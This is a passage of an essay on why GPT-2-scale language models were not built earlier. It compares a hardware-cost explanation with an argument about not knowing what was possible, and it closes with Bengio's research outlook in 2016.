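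Many of the basic ideas are old. Shannon wrote about predicting the next word in 1948. Frank Rosenblatt invented a simple artificial neuron in 1957 and had discussed networks with several layers by 1962. Several people found early forms of backpropagation before it came into general use in the 1980s. In 1990, Bernard Widrow and Michael Lehr wrote that slow computers were keeping neural networks small.

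Some important ideas were still missing, but Brown and Fogelson think researchers would have found them sooner with faster computers. Impressive results would have shown which approaches to pursue and attracted more people and money. They similarly argue that the web contains so much text because computers became cheap enough for a huge number of people to own one.

Brown and Fogelson estimate the price of 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly what they think it takes to train a current frontier model, to show that early researchers could not simply have spent more. The second column of prices shows their estimates divided by 100,000, which gives the price of GPT-2's 10²¹ FLOP.

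| Hardware | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²¹ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| ENIAC, 1946 | $9 billion trillion | $90,000 trillion |
| Titan, the fastest supercomputer of 2012 | $12 billion | $120,000 |
| Rented H100 chips, 2026 | $105 million | $1,050 |

All prices are in present-day dollars, and the one for Titan assumes that programs use 25% of its peak speed. By these figures, computation became about 700 billion times cheaper between 1946 and 2012 and another 114 times cheaper after that. (The post gives the first figure as 719 trillion, but its own inputs imply 719 billion.)

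The hardware argument is very convincing for Bengio and colleagues, who had the ideas. Their cluster would have needed 14,000 years to train GPT-2, however confident they were that it would work. Finding out how to train such a model also takes far more computing than one successful run. Researchers compared hundreds of smaller models to learn how to balance model size against the amount of training text, and most new designs fail. Each failure at full size would have taken weeks on BlueGene/L, then the world's fastest computer.

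The argument is weaker for the years just before GPT-2. The price of 10²¹ FLOP had fallen to about $120,000 by 2012, so hardware efficiency can't directly explain the wait until 2019. Brown and Fogelson could answer that ideas lag behind cheap hardware because researchers need years of experiments. That fits the dates, since Adam, residual connections and the Transformer all came after 2012. But this explanation is hard to test, because it would fit a delay of three years or fifteen equally well.

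Google's use of computing power also suggests that something besides hardware was holding language models back. Epoch AI estimates that the largest n-gram model Google described in 2007 took 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP on 1,500 machines, about 1/700 of GPT-2's total. If each machine sustained 5 billion FLOP per second, the same cluster would have needed four years to train GPT-2, so hardware was still a serious obstacle in 2007, even for Google. But the neural language model that Google trained on 6 billion words in 2013 took only 2.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, less than twice as much as the 2007 model, although computing had become much cheaper by then.

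### Not knowing what was possible

Dynomight gives the second answer and illustrates it with a story about ancient Rome. The Romans never explored the Atlantic because they had no reason to think there was anything worth finding. If they had come across a chest of gold labeled as coming from an island in the middle of the ocean, they might well have learned to build better ships.

In a second story, which is closer to the case, civilization collapses, and after a thousand years people have rebuilt the technology of 2005. All they remember about language models is that 10²¹ FLOP and a huge amount of text are enough to train one that writes usefully. Dynomight thinks they would probably build one earlier than we did, without waiting for the computers of 2018.

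In 2000, nobody knew how to make language models much better, how much it would cost, how long it would take or how good they would become. By contrast, when the United States decided in 1961 to land on the moon, engineers knew the physics of getting there and everyone could see that success would be spectacular, which justified an enormous investment. Dynomight argues that when so much is unknown, progress comes in small steps. Cheaper computing let people try more demanding models, the results attracted more researchers and money, and these produced better ideas and results. Scaling laws later made it possible to plan large investments.

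In a passage quoted by Willison, Karpathy recalled that around 2011 progress seemed to depend mainly on better algorithms, and he was not sure what he would have done with a computer ten times as big. After GPT-3, he knew exactly what he would do with one. Gwern, a writer who followed the field closely, observed that GPT-3 was expensive for a deep learning project but cheap by the standards of government or military budgets. If a government had known what $9 million of computer time could produce, the price would not have stopped it.

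Spending followed the same pattern. For investment in computing, Brown and Fogelson use growth rates of 1.5-fold per year from 1946 to 2012 and 4.3-fold per year since then. Cheap hardware had been improving all along, but the change comes just after AlexNet, which gave investors a reason to spend by showing that larger networks could beat other methods. Brown and Fogelson instead see the faster spending as a final push made possible by decades of hardware progress.

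Even knowing that GPT-2 was possible, the people in Dynomight's story would still have had to find a suitable design in late 2005. GPT-2 has 48 layers, and according to Bengio, researchers found a way to train deep networks only around 2005 or 2006. LSTMs were available, but if the measurements from small models hold at this scale, an LSTM would have needed on the order of a hundred times as much computation to match a Transformer, turning 56 days on BlueGene/L into about 15 years.

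In 2011, Sutskever, Martens and Hinton put some hope in brute force but lacked the computing power. Sutskever later co-wrote *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the GPT-2 paper.

Both explanations describe a loop in which results bring in people and money, and in both, cheaper computing starts the loop. Brown and Fogelson think faster computers would have started it sooner, while Dynomight thinks a convincing reason to use existing computers would have. For 2000, the hardware explanation is clearly stronger, since even the fastest computer in the world would have needed more than six years to train GPT-2. By 2012 the computation was affordable, but people lacked the methods and a reason to try anything so large.

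### What Bengio expected in 2016

Yoshua Bengio was optimistic about language in an early 2016 interview with David Beyer for the publisher O'Reilly, two years before the first GPT. He said his group had started testing neural language models "at a rather small scale", that others had since trained larger models on more text, and that the field was moving toward real understanding.

But when he described what should come next, he talked about networks that could use a memory and reason through a sequence of steps, and did not mention making next-word predictors much larger. He was also excited about DeepMind's Go program because a game between a person and a machine resembles a conversation, and he thought similar methods might help with dialogue.

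Bengio considered unsupervised learning, in which a machine learns without labeled examples, one of the main unsolved problems. Next-word prediction needs no labels, and he had been working on it for 16 years, but he gave image generation as his example. He thought it might take decades before machines could learn on their own as children do, by observing the world and working out the causes of what they see.

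That goal is more ambitious than what GPT-3 achieved four years later, so GPT-3 did not prove the forecast wrong. He may also have held views that he didn't mention in a short interview on many subjects. Still, by 2016 the computation for GPT-2 would have cost less than many research grants, and Bengio, who had introduced neural language modeling on a large scale, was looking elsewhere for the next advance.
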